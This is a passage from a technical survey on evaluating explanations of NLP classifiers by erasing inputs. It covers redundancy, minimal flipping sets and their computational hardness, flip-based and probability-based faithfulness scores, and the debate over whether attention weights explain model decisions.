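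The five-item classifier in the previous section contains a milder case of overlap. No single erasure flips its decision for class A. Erasing item b lowers the margin by 0.82, and erasing item c lowers it by 0.61, for a total of 1.43. But erasing both lowers it by 2.00, to −0.45, and the decision flips to B. With the other three items in place, the interaction of b and c is about −0.6. When one of the two is erased, renormalisation gives the other a larger share of the weight, which partly offsets the loss.

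This overlap depends on how the experimenter erases items. Without renormalisation, erasing b would lower the margin by 1.00, erasing c would lower it by 0.80, and erasing both would lower it by 1.80, so the effects would add without interacting. The decision would still flip only when both were erased, because neither loss alone would bring the margin below zero. Checking only whether the decision flips can therefore miss an item's importance, even in a model that just adds up its evidence.

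The scores also depend on which output is measured. Suppose two words each add 5 to the margin for a class and nothing else affects it. Erasing one word lowers the probability of the class from 0.99995 to 0.993, so its leave-one-out score is only 0.007. Erasing both lowers the probability to 0.5. Judged by these probabilities, each word looks almost unnecessary and the two seem to be backups for each other, even though each contributes half of the evidence when measured by the margin and they don't interact.

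Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions like these. They want studies to state how their method defines an absent feature, because the scores depend on that definition.

### Redundancy in the word vectors

The information available to a model before training can also be redundant. In the GloVe experiment by Li and colleagues, dimension 26 became dominant only in networks trained without dimension 31. Dimension 26 therefore held useful information despite its lower score in the original networks.

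Networks trained without either dimension were about as accurate as the originals on the seven classification tasks. Accuracy was slightly higher on six of them and fell from 25.6% to 25.0% on the seventh, identifying a word's shape (a pattern based on its number of characters). On the eighth task, predicting how common a word is, which both dimensions reflect, the error rose by 18%.

The training method can also change how much a network depends on any one part. Li and colleagues trained some networks with dropout, which randomly sets some values to zero during training. The importance scores were then more even, and dimensions 31 and 26 lost most of their influence in most tasks. They attribute this to dropout forcing a network to use other dimensions whenever the dominant one is missing. Because such a network was trained with values missing, single dimensions should have low scores even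 if they matter together.

### Erasing items in groups

Erasing several items together can reveal backups. Erasing pairs would be enough for the either-word classifier, but if a question has three sentences about sport and any one of them settles the topic, all three must be erased before the decision can change. An experimenter who doesn't know the number of backups in advance would have to try every possible set of items.

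With n items there are n single erasures, n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and 2ⁿ sets, counting the empty one. For 20 items, that means 20 single erasures, 190 pairs and 1,048,576 sets. A four-sentence Amazon review has only 16 sets of sentences, so trying them all is easy. But the average IMDB review has 395 words, and the number of possible sets of words has 119 digits.

Exact Shapley values have the same problem because they depend on the output for every set. Štrumbelj and Kononenko dealt with it by sampling, and faster approximations have followed. Covert and colleagues regard the Shapley value as the most complete summary of how a model works, but note that even these approximations are considerably slower than the fastest removal methods.

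Erasing a group also doesn't show how much each member contributed. If someone deletes "not" and "good" together and the decision flips, the result doesn't show whether deleting "not" alone would have been enough. The decision can flip even if one of the deleted words contributed nothing. Finding out which words mattered requires erasing smaller groups.

Larger erasures also leave a text or internal representation that is less like those that occurred in training. The model's output may then change because the input is unusual rather than because the erased items were important. Erasing one item at a time reduces this problem by staying closer to the original, though it misses items that can substitute for one another.

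### Finding interactions in language models

Recent methods try to find the important interactions without testing every set of inputs. According to *SPEX* (2025), earlier methods for scoring interactions could handle only about 20 inputs, while its algorithm can handle about 1,000. The algorithm treats the model as a black box, so it also works on models whose internals are not public.

The approach is to run the language model on versions of a prompt with different parts masked, then fit a simpler function that predicts the output from the parts that remain. This function is a sum of terms, one for each set of parts. The size of a term, called its Fourier coefficient, measures how important that set is. In the toy classifiers, the coefficient of the pair is the interaction score divided by 4, so it is −¼ for the either-word classifier and +¼ for the both-words classifier. The single-word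 coefficients are the same in both classifiers.

A prompt with 1,000 parts has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible coefficients. The method is practical only because it assumes that nearly all of them are close to zero and that the large ones involve few parts. *ProxySPEX* (2025) adds that interactions in language models are often hierarchical. If three words have a strong joint effect, smaller groups among them usually have one too. *ProxySPEX* uses this to run the language model fewer times. Once the simpler function is accurate, Shapley values and other common scores are easy to compute from it.

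*SPEX* was tested on three long-text datasets whose tasks require a model to combine different parts of the input. For large inputs, its function reproduced the language model's outputs up to 20% better than methods that score each part separately. On HotpotQA, where answering a question usually means combining facts from different passages, the interactions also matched human annotations. This match makes the explanations plausible, but how accurately they reproduce the model's outputs is better evidence that they are faithful.

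These assumptions suit small groups of words that work together, but are less suited to heavy redundancy. Suppose any one of ten sentences is enough for a decision, so the decision changes only when all ten are erased. Each of the 1,023 possible groups of these sentences then has a Fourier coefficient of size 1/1,024. A function that ignored all these coefficients and always predicted the original decision would be right for 1,023 of the 1,024 ways of keeping or erasing the sentences. It would be wrong only when all ten are erased, which is the only case that reveals what the decision depended on.

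## How are removals counted until the decision flips?

Since nobody can try every group of items, a compromise is to keep erasing items until the decision flips and count the removals.

The count needs a benchmark, which is the smallest number of removals that could have flipped the decision. Li and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem. Let e be the text, L(e) the model's label for it, D a set of words from the text, and |D| the number of words in D:

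minimise |D| subject to L(e without D) ≠ L(e)

The solution is a minimal flipping set, the smallest set of items that flips the decision when erased together. Its size distinguishes the two toy classifiers from the previous section. The set contains two words for "dull and wooden" but only one for "not good", where erasing either word flips the decision.

### Why exact search is infeasible

An exact search can try removing every single word, then every pair, then every triple, and stop at the first flip. This always finds the smallest set of words whose removal flips the decision, if one exists, but it is practical only when that set is very small. For an average Amazon review of 73 words, testing the sets of four alone takes more than a million model runs.

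Li and colleagues call the problem intractable for long texts because the search has to enumerate combinations of words, though a cleverer method might avoid this. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) give a stronger reason in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They study models with yes/no features and a yes/no output, and ask whether changing at most k features of an input can change the output. They show that this problem is NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered neural networks. An efficient algorithm for it would therefore also solve a large family of other problems that have no known efficient algorithm. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists.

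Their problem allows changes in both directions, so a solution may add a missing feature as well as remove one. Erasure only removes. But the removal-only problem is also hard, as a short argument shows. Suppose a network flags a text if it contains both words of at least one pair on a list. It needs only one hidden unit for each pair of words u and v:

unit for the pair = max(0, x_u + x_v − 1)

Here x_u is 1 if word u is present and 0 if it isn't, so the unit outputs 1 only when both words are present. The network flags the text if the units add up to 1 or more. If a text contains all the listed words, unflagging it requires erasing at least one word from every pair. Finding the smallest set of words to erase is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-complete.

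These results concern the worst case, and an ordinary film review may be much easier. Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm exists even in the worst case for single-layer perceptrons and for a class of models that includes decision trees. In a linear two-class model, each word adds a fixed amount to the margin, so one can erase the strongest supporters of the decision until the margin changes sign, because no other set of the same size removes more support. In a decision tree, one can count how many of the input's features would have to change to reach each leaf with a different label.

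Finding the fewest features that guarantee a decision, whatever values the other features take, is even harder. Barceló and colleagues place this problem for multilayer perceptrons in a class widely believed to be larger than NP.

### Searches that settle for a short set

Martens and Provost applied a best-first search to document classifiers in 2014. The search keeps track of the sets of words it has tried erasing, takes the one that brought the model closest to a flip, and extends it with each remaining word in turn. In the five-item example, where the classifier chooses class A with a margin of 1.55, the search first erases each item alone. Erasing b leaves the lowest margin, 0.73, so the search next tries b with each of the other items. Erasing c as well lowers the margin to −0.45 and flips the decision. This takes at most nine runs of the classifier, compared with up to 15 for trying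 each item alone and then every pair.

Such a search can overcount removals when words back each other up, meaning that one can support the decision after another is erased. Erasing only one of them has little effect, so the search may not extend that set. It may instead erase words that each have a small effect on their own, and find a larger set that flips the decision before it finds the smaller one.

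Li and colleagues train a second model to choose the words. This model, called the policy, goes through the text and gives each word a probability of being erased, based on the classifier's internal representation of that word. The classifier itself stays fixed. The policy learns by reinforcement learning, which means that it tries out erasures and adjusts its probabilities to increase a reward. The main part of the reward is:

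1 / |D| if the label changes, and 0 if it doesn't

The reward is 1 if erasing one word flips the label, and ½ if erasing two words does. The incentive to erase fewer words weakens quickly as the set grows, since cutting it from eleven words to ten raises the reward by only 0.009.

The reward also subtracts a penalty, γ, for each switch between keeping and erasing words within a sentence. This favors erasing whole phrases, which are easier to read as an explanation, but it means the policy no longer strictly minimizes the number of words erased. If the label flips, erasing three separate words in the middle of a sentence involves six switches and gives a reward of ⅓ − 6γ, while erasing four adjacent words there involves two switches and gives ¼ − 2γ. The longer phrase gives the higher reward once γ exceeds about 0.02.

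Li and colleagues tried this on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, with classifiers that predict separate ratings from 1 to 5 for value, rooms, service and location. The reviews often mix praise and complaints. One praises a hotel's location and staff but complains about dirty rooms and trolley noise, so a good explanation of the rooms rating has to come from the text about rooms. In the sample results, the policy picked out phrases about the relevant aspect. It had to erase more words to flip the decision of a bidirectional LSTM than that of a memory network, a model with attention over words and sentences. For the LSTM, it also sometimes erased passages about other aspects.

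Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the memory network is the better model. It was more accurate than the LSTM on all four aspects, with 39.4% against the LSTM's 29.8% for rooms. But the LSTM's sets may be longer either because its decisions depend on more words or because the policy is worse at finding short sets from its representations. The policy isn't guaranteed to find the shortest set.

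### Following a ranking from the top

Serrano and Smith don't search for the minimal flipping set. They take a ranking that already exists and measure how many items they have to erase when they follow it. Nguyen had compared rankings in a similar way in 2018, alongside human judgements. For attention weights, the procedure is:

1. Run the model on the whole text and record its decision.
2. Rank the n attended items from the highest attention weight to the lowest.
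3. Set the weight of the top item to zero, renormalise the others, and rerun the classification layer.
4. If the decision is the same, erase the next item too, without restoring the earlier ones. Stop at the first flip.
5. Divide the number of erased items by n. The result is the flip fraction.
6. Repeat the test on the same text with other rankings.

Serrano and Smith expect the top items of a useful ranking to explain the decision concisely, as a minimal set of necessary information. They compare the attention ranking with a random order and with the two gradient rankings from the single-item tests, one of which also uses the attention weight.

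In the five-item example, attention ranks the items in the order a, b, c, d, e. A second ranking orders them by leave-one-out score, from the largest fall in the margin to the largest rise, which gives b, c, e, d, a. The table shows the margin for class A after each removal. After the fifth removal the layer outputs zeros, and because this classifier has no bias, the margin is zero.

| Items erased | Margin, attention order | Margin, leave-one-out order |
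|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.55 | 1.55 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −3.00 | −0.20 |
| 4 | −3.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Removing items in attention order flips the decision at the third removal, for a flip fraction of 0.60, while the leave-one-out order flips it at the second, for a flip fraction of 0.40. Since erasing two items is enough, the three items from the attention order can't be a minimal set. Restoring a while b and c stay erased leaves the decision at B, which confirms that erasing a was unnecessary.

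A ranking that loses to a rival is not minimal, but beating every rival tested doesn't prove that it is. If the only rival had been a random order that needed four removals, the attention order would have won, but its set would still have been one item larger than necessary. Proving that a set of k items is minimal requires checking that no smaller set flips the decision. The check is easy in this example because no single erasure flips the decision. Of the ten pairs, only b with c does, so it is the only minimal flipping set. For a text that needs 20 removals, there are too many smaller sets to try them all.

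### Choices that change the count

The experimenter can keep the original ranking or recompute it after each removal. In the table's leave-one-out order, item a comes last because erasing it from the full text helps class A. But after b and c are erased, a is the only item left that supports A, and erasing it would lower the margin from −0.45 to −3.00, so it comes third in a recomputed ranking. The fixed ranking puts e and d before it, and the decision flips back to A at the fourth removal.

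Recomputing a ranking by attention weight after each removal doesn't change it if the experimenter only zeroes weights and renormalises, since renormalisation keeps the remaining weights in the same order. It can change the ranking if the experimenter deletes words from the text and reruns the whole model. Recomputing also takes more computation. For a 73-word review, erasing every word in a fixed order takes 73 runs after the ranking is known, while recomputing leave-one-out scores after every removal takes 2,701 runs in all. A heat map shows the user one fixed ranking, so if only the recomputed version flips the decision early, this is evidence for the search procedure rather than for the heat map.

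The size of the items also limits which flip fractions are possible. A review split into four sentences can only have a flip fraction of 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 or 1, whereas the same review split into 73 words can have one as low as 0.014. The fraction alone doesn't show how many words were erased. A tenth of an average-length Amazon review is about seven words, while a tenth of an average-length IMDB review is about 40. Someone who wants to know whether an explanation is short enough to read needs the count itself.

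For some texts, the decision never changes. If it still stands when only one item is left, Serrano and Smith erase that item too, which gives the classification layer a vector of zeros. The layer still outputs a class, and if this default class is the one the model originally predicted, the last removal can't change the decision. Serrano and Smith exclude these texts. They also exclude texts with only one attended item, because there is only one way to rank it.

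Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, instead assign a score of 1 to a text that never flips. This choice can change the average substantially. If eight texts flip after 30% of their items are removed and two never flip, the average flip fraction is 0.30 when the two are excluded and 0.44 when they count as 1.

Whether the decision on a text ever flips can also depend on the ranking. Suppose the five-item classifier has a bias of +0.3 in favour of A, so that A is its default class. The attention order still flips the decision at the third removal. The order d, e, b, c, a never flips it, because it removes the evidence against A first. Excluding the text only for the second order would hide that order's failure. For a fair comparison, the experimenter has to exclude the text for every ranking or count the failure as 1.

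The removal method also affects the count. Serrano and Smith zero attention weights, while Zhou and Shah delete words from the text. Flip fractions from the two methods aren't directly comparable, even for the same text and model.

### Scores based on flips

The simplest score checks only the first removal. Chrysostomou and Aletras used it to compare explanation methods, and it appears in later work as "decision flip, most informative token":

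top-token flip rate = share of texts whose decision flips when the top-ranked item is erased

A higher rate is better. The score ignores the rest of the ranking and, like any single erasure, misses backup items that can support the same decision. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) reports that, in Chrysostomou and Aletras's results, the rate is 14% or less for recent explanation methods, so the great majority of texts get the same score, no flip.

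Zhou and Shah argue that leave-one-out scores give the best possible ranking by this measure, because the top item is the one whose removal most lowers the predicted class's probability. This is right for two classes but can fail for more, because a flip also depends on the runner-up's probability. Suppose three classes have probabilities 0.40, 0.38 and 0.22. Erasing one word changes them to 0.35, 0.34 and 0.31, and erasing another changes them to 0.38, 0.42 and 0.20. The first word has the higher leave-one-out score, but only erasing the second flips the decision.

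The flip fraction follows the ranking further:

flip fraction = (number of top-ranked items erased at the first flip) / n

A lower fraction is better. Zhou and Shah credit this score to Serrano and Smith, while Palikhe and colleagues credit it to Chrysostomou. The score handles backups better than the top-token flip rate because removal continues until they are gone. It ignores everything after the first flip and any change in probability before it. If removing the first item in a ranking lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.51 but the flip comes ten items later, the score doesn't reflect that early drop. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* adds that the fraction depends on the model's default class as well as on the ranking, since a flip is less likely when the model gives the empty text the same class as the original.

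An experimenter could also continue to the end and average the flips over all the cut-offs, leaving out the last one, where nothing remains:

flip average = (number of cut-offs from 1 to n − 1 at which the decision differs from the original) / (n − 1)

A higher average is better. If the decision never flips back, the average contains the same information as the flip fraction, because a first flip at removal k gives an average of (n − k) / (n − 1). It adds information only when the decision returns to the original class, as in the leave-one-out order above. It still doesn't measure how far the probability moves.

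### Accuracy as words disappear

Deletion curves apply the same idea to a whole collection of texts. In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network that sorted newsgroup posts into 20 topics with 80% accuracy. For the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 words after preprocessing, they ranked each post's words, erased them in order by setting their word vectors to zero, and tracked the accuracy.

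They compared two explanation methods. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the network's output score for a class and passes it back layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to its contribution, until the score is divided among the words. A word's share can be negative. Sensitivity analysis uses the squared gradient of the output score, which measures how strongly a small change to a word's vector would affect the score and can't be negative.

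In the first test, Arras and colleagues took the posts that the network had classified correctly and erased the highest-ranked words first. Accuracy fell fastest with LRP, more slowly with sensitivity analysis, and most slowly with random deletions. The curve of accuracy against deletions is also a flip score. The original decisions were all correct, so the accuracy after a given number of deletions is the share of posts whose decision matches the original.

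In the second test, they erased words from the posts that the network had misclassified, starting with the words that scored lowest for the correct class. Accuracy rose fastest with LRP, because its lowest scores belong to words that count against the correct class. Sensitivity analysis did worse than random deletion because its lowest scores belong to words that hardly affect the decision, so erasing them corrects few mistakes.

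The second test needs the true labels and doesn't count a flip to another wrong class, so it suits error analysis better than checking explanations. Both curves also hide when individual posts flip, since a slow decline could mean that every post flips late or that some flip early and others never do. A longer follow-up, *What is Relevant in a Text Document?* (Arras, Horn and colleagues, 2016), also reports that LRP identifies relevant words better than sensitivity analysis.

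### Scores based on probabilities

Graded scores measure how far the probability of the original class falls, whether or not the decision flips. The first section defined comprehensiveness and sufficiency for one selected set of words. To apply them to a ranking, Zhou and Shah average over every cut-off, with p(x) as the original probability and l as the number of top-ranked items:

average comprehensiveness = 1 / (n + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(x without the top l items)]

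average sufficiency = 1 / (n + 1) × Σ [p(x) − p(the top l items alone)]

Both sums run from l = 0 to n. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The first average is also called the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), a name from research on image classifiers. The second is equivalent to erasing items from the bottom of the ranking up, because keeping the top l items means removing all the others.

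These scores capture gradual changes that a flip count misses, but they don't show whether the decision changed. A fall from 0.99 to 0.60 counts for more than a fall from 0.55 to 0.45, although in a two-class model only the second flips the decision. The size of a fall also depends on the model. A model that starts at 0.55 can't lose more than 0.55, however good the ranking. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* describes recent work that normalises AOPC to allow comparisons between models and between texts.

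The scores can disagree even in the five-item example. This table adds the leave-one-out ranking recomputed after each removal, which orders the items b, c, a, d, e, with d and e tied at the end.

| Score | Attention order | Fixed leave-one-out order | Recomputed leave-one-out order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top item flips the decision | no | no | no |
| Flip fraction (lower is better) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
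| Flip average (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Average comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Average sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.06 | −0.03 | −0.02 |

The attention order takes more removals to flip the decision than the fixed leave-one-out order, but has higher comprehensiveness. The average gives the third and fourth cut-offs as much weight as the second, and by then the attention order has removed all the support for A, while the fixed leave-one-out order still has item a. For a short explanation, the early cut-offs should matter more, and the flip fraction reflects that. The leave-one-out order also does better on sufficiency, because b and c alone make the classifier almost certain of A.

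Two further scores use rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders match and −1 when they are reversed. The deletion version compares the explanation's scores with the fall in probability when each item is erased alone. Leave-one-out scores get 1 by definition, and the attention weights in the five-item example get −0.1. This score covers the whole ranking but leaves out joint effects, so it misses backups. The insertion version starts with an empty text, adds items from least to most important, and measures how consistently the probability rises, regardless of the size of each rise.

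### Searching for the best ranking

A graded score can guide a search because it shows how much each partial ranking has lowered the probability, whereas a flip count is the same for all partial rankings of the same length until the decision flips. Zhou and Shah use a graded score in a beam search for the ranking with the largest difference between average comprehensiveness and average sufficiency. The search tries each word in first place, keeps the best 100 candidates, extends each with every remaining word, and again keeps the best 100, until it has ranked all the words.

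They tested it on RoBERTa, a transformer language model, trained to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative. The sentences average 19 words, which have about 10¹⁷ possible orders.

| Ranking | Average comprehensiveness | Average sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.218 | 0.212 |
| Gradient | 0.327 | 0.108 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.509 | 0.040 |
| SHAP | 0.612 | 0.034 |
| LIME | 0.682 | 0.033 |
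| Beam search | 0.740 | 0.020 |

The random ranking has a comprehensiveness well above zero, because deleting enough words of any kind lowers the probability, so other scores are meaningful only when compared with this baseline. Leave-one-out comes fourth on comprehensiveness, although in a two-class task like this one no ranking can beat it on the top-token flip rate. The best word to remove first is evidently a poor guide to the best sequence of removals. The beam search beats LIME on both scores, so LIME's rankings are not the best possible by these measures. The beam search's rankings may not be the best possible either, because it discards most candidates along the way, but Zhou and Shah found little improvement from keeping more than ten candidates at a time.

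## What have flip counts shown about attention weights?

In models whose encoders mix information between tokens, attention weights rank the attended items better than chance but usually worse than gradients do. Serrano and Smith found this by computing flip counts for the 24 classifiers from their single-item tests, 16 of which have a recurrent or convolutional encoder. They erased each text's items in four orders: at random, by attention weight, by gradient (how fast the top class's probability changes with each weight), and by gradient times attention weight.

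In 10 of the 16 models with encoders, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals to flip the decision than the attention ranking did in more than half of the test texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the attention weight often needed slightly fewer still, but the gradient alone came close, so most of the product's advantage over plain attention comes from the gradient.

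Attention weights are at a disadvantage in flip counts because they are never negative and so, unlike the gradient, can't distinguish an item that supports the decision from one that opposes it. In the five-item example, the gradient is proportional to each item's evidence, so erasing items in gradient order removes items b and c first. This flips the decision one removal sooner than attention order, which starts with item a despite its weak evidence.

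Serrano and Smith acknowledge that a large weight might instead mark an item that pushes the model strongly towards any class, including one it did not choose. Ranking items that favour a losing class highly does not improve attention's flip count. But people who highlight the most-attended words usually present them as reasons for the model's decision, and the flip count does test that claim.

### Losing the first removal and winning the count

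In the single-item tests, removing the gradient's top item flipped fewer decisions than removing the most-attended item in at least 10 of the 24 models. Only eight of the 24 lack an encoder, so in at least two models with encoders, the gradient ranking must have done worse than attention in the single-item test but better in the group test.

The gradient describes how the output responds to a slight change in a weight, whereas erasure removes the whole weight. An item with a tiny weight can have the largest gradient in the text, but erasing it barely changes the output. Erasing the most-attended item removes the most weight, which helps the attention ranking on the first removal. This helps less on later removals, when the ranking must continue to identify items that support the decision. Serrano and Smith infer that the gradient ranking gains its lead in texts where both rankings need several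 removals to change the decision.

They also added up the original attention weights of all the items erased by the time the decision flipped. For most models, this total was often at least 0.25 lower when items were ranked by the gradient or the product than when they were ranked by attention. They take this as a sign that the rankings differ substantially near the top, not just among the tiny weights at the bottom. Some of the gap is unavoidable, though, because erasing items in attention order removes the most weight possible for any given number of items.

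### Why the flips came late

Even the better rankings often required surprisingly many removals to change the decision. For some combinations of model and ranking, the median flip fraction was 1 or nearly 1, so in half the texts the decision didn't change until almost every item had been removed. This was most noticeable in the word-level recurrent models, because their texts often contain hundreds of tokens and only a few can have large weights. Once those few are removed, the decision depends on items whose weights are close to zero. Serrano and Smith point out that a set of several hundred words would be a poor explanation even if it were minimal, since nobody can consider that many words at once.

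They suspected that a classifier's encoder might spread the information from a few important words over the vectors of many others. Koehn and Knowles had already seen recurrent encoders in translation systems shift a word's information to a neighbouring position, which left the attention weights off by one.

An invented example shows how this delays a flip. A classifier labels a five-word review as positive or negative. The word "superb" contributes +4 toward a positive label, and each of the other words contributes −0.5. The attention weight is 0.40 on "superb" and 0.15 on each of the others. One version of the classifier has no encoder. In the other version, an encoder replaces each word's evidence with 20% of its own value plus 80% of the five-word average of 0.4.

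| | No encoder | Mixing encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence at "superb" | +4.00 | +1.12 |
| Evidence at each other word | −0.50 | +0.22 |
| Margin for positive, whole text | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| Margin after zeroing the weight on "superb" | −0.50 | 0.22 |
| Margin after deleting "superb" from the text | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Both versions rate the review positive, and attention correctly ranks "superb" first in both. The decision flips at the first removal without the encoder, but with it, the other four vectors each carry enough information from "superb" to support a positive rating alone, so the decision doesn't change until the last one is removed. Deleting "superb" from the text flips the decision in both versions, because the encoder can no longer spread the word's information to the other vectors.

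A decision can therefore flip late even when the ranking is right, so a late flip alone isn't evidence against it. The stronger evidence against attention is that removing items in order of their gradients flipped the decision sooner in the same models, with the same vectors.

Serrano and Smith's results fit this account. In the word-level models, decisions flipped after many removals with a recurrent encoder, fewer with a convolutional encoder, which mixes only nearby words, and the fewest with no encoder. The difference between recurrent and convolutional encoders was much smaller in the sentence-level models, where the texts contain so few sentences that a sentence's neighbours make up much of the document.

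Attention had its best result in the study on models with no encoder, where it did about as well as the gradient or better, though the product of the two was often better still.

However, the word-level models without encoders were 3 to 6 percentage points less accurate than the recurrent ones, and random removals mostly flipped their decisions sooner too, which suggests that the decisions were fragile. The effect was strongest on Amazon reviews, where only 12.4% needed more than half their words removed under the slowest of the four rankings, and at most 2.8% did under the other three. Some of the early flips therefore reflect weaker decisions rather than better-placed information.

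Chrysostomou and Aletras later found much the same order with five encoders, including BERT, a transformer in which every token's vector can draw on every other token. They deleted tokens from the text instead of zeroing weights. These are the mean flip fractions for their unmodified models, over five datasets and two ways of computing attention:

| Encoder | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × attention |
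|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Each word processed separately | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

In the last row, attention needs about twice as many removals as the gradient even though no mixing takes place, which conflicts with Serrano and Smith's result. The removal method can't be the cause, because without mixing, deleting a word is equivalent to zeroing its weight and renormalising. The two studies used different tasks and slightly different word-level models, which may explain the conflict. Contextualisation still seems to account for much, but not all, of attention's poor performance.

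Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, measured the mixing directly. They used gradients to estimate each input word's share of the influence on an internal vector, then computed how evenly that influence was spread, from 0 (one word has all of it) to 1 (all words have equal shares). Recurrent models scored 0.71 on IMDB reviews, 0.75 on newsgroup posts and 0.93 on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The attention weights agreed notably better with the importance of the internal vectors than with that of the input words.

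The paper's main target is sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero so that only a few items are highlighted. On IMDB, the weights agreed less with the importance of the input words as attention became sparser. Meister and colleagues suspect that sparsity makes the model spread information over more vectors. Their measure of this spread gives the idea little support in the recurrent models, where it rose from 0.71 to 0.72 on IMDB and fell slightly on the other two datasets. Still, the few vectors that sparse attention highlights clearly do not correspond to a few input words.

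### Would other weights have done as well?

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should produce a different prediction. They tested both expectations on text classification, question answering and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), mostly with bidirectional LSTMs.

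Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings of words agree. It is the share of word pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so a τ of 0.4 means that they agree on 70% of pairs. With the recurrent encoder, the mean τ between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across datasets and classes, and the mean τ between attention and leave-one-out scores ranged from 0.05 to 0.44. With an encoder that processes each word separately, agreement with gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84, so the choice of encoder also affects this test, which doesn't involve flips.

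τ gives every pair of words equal weight, so the order of hundreds of irrelevant words can swamp agreement about the few that matter. Jain and Wallace concede this, but reply that the same noise should also depress the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores, which was higher in almost every dataset. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, used Pearson correlation instead, which large scores dominate. Their ordinary LSTM had a correlation of 0.80 between attention and gradients on IMDB, where Jain and Wallace's mean τ was 0.37. These are different measures on separately trained models, but the gap suggests that attention may identify the leading words better than τ implies. A flip count has less of this problem when the flip comes early, because it ignores the order of everything after it.

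To test the second expectation, Jain and Wallace kept a text's vectors and shuffled the attention weights among them 100 times. The prediction often changed little, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the output by at most 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. For many texts, they found weights almost as different from the originals as possible. In one negative film review, most of the attention moved from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed the same.

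The main exception was recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries. When the model predicted diabetes, shuffling the weights changed the output considerably, probably because a few specific words revealed the diagnosis.

The shuffling result may be due to the vectors rather than the ranking. If all the vectors are alike, any weights give the same average, just as erasing one of five equally scathing sentences changes nothing. Jain and Wallace's conclusion still holds in that case, because a highlighted "waste" can't be the only reason for a prediction that the model would also have made with "was" highlighted. Their test doesn't identify a better ranking, but a flip count can, by finding a smaller set of items whose removal is enough to change the decision.

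### The reply from Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation experiments convincing but disputed the rest. They argue that a trained model computes its weights from its vectors, so weights chosen by an outside search give little evidence of what that model could have done. The search also had great freedom, because it started afresh for every review and could adjust one weight per token, or 179 for an average IMDB review, while keeping a single output number fixed. They add that people use attention as *an* explanation, not as the only possible one, so finding another doesn't make it false.

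"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the models needed attention at all. When an LSTM had to give every token the same weight, its F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on one news task and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. On the diabetes task, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. The paper dropped the two news tasks from its later experiments, because a model that does equally well with uniform weights can't be used to test whether useful weights are explanations.

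Next they trained eight models from different random starting points to see how much attention weights normally vary. The weights were fairly stable on film-review sentences. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied so much between these models that Jain and Wallace's alternative weights for that class look less remarkable.

They also passed the weights to a simpler model that looks at each word separately, and trained it with those weights fixed. The table shows its F1 scores:

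| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Ordinary LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarially trained LSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simpler model performed better with the ordinary LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself, so the LSTM's weights contain information about which words are useful for the task. This doesn't show that the weights are faithful, since the useful words may not be the ones the LSTM relied on for a particular decision.

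The last row comes from a whole model that Wiegreffe and Pinter trained to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. The new model meets their own objection to Jain and Wallace because it computes its weights itself and applies one set of parameters to every text. On IMDB it scored 0.906, as good as the original, and its weights had an average JS divergence of 0.405 from the original's (the maximum is about 0.69). They found such models for all four remaining tasks. The divergences were mostly smaller than in Jain and Wallace's search, but Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the result should make anyone looking for the one true explanation in the weights cautious.

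They count it against the adversarial weights that most were poor guides for the simpler model. But those weights may still have accurately described the adversarial model. Meister and colleagues argue that training for different weights probably makes the encoder move information to other positions. If the adversarial model had moved the information from "waste" into the vector at "was", a large weight on "was" would accurately show which vector mattered to it, even though that weight would be useless to a model that sees only the word "was".

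Wiegreffe and Pinter's objections apply only partly to the flip counts. Zeroing a weight also gives the classification layer a set of weights that the attention layer didn't compute. But Serrano and Smith did this for all four rankings and drew conclusions only about how the later layers use the vectors. They also don't assume that an explanation must be unique. A second set of the same size that flips the decision wouldn't count against attention, but a smaller one does.

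### Training the vectors apart

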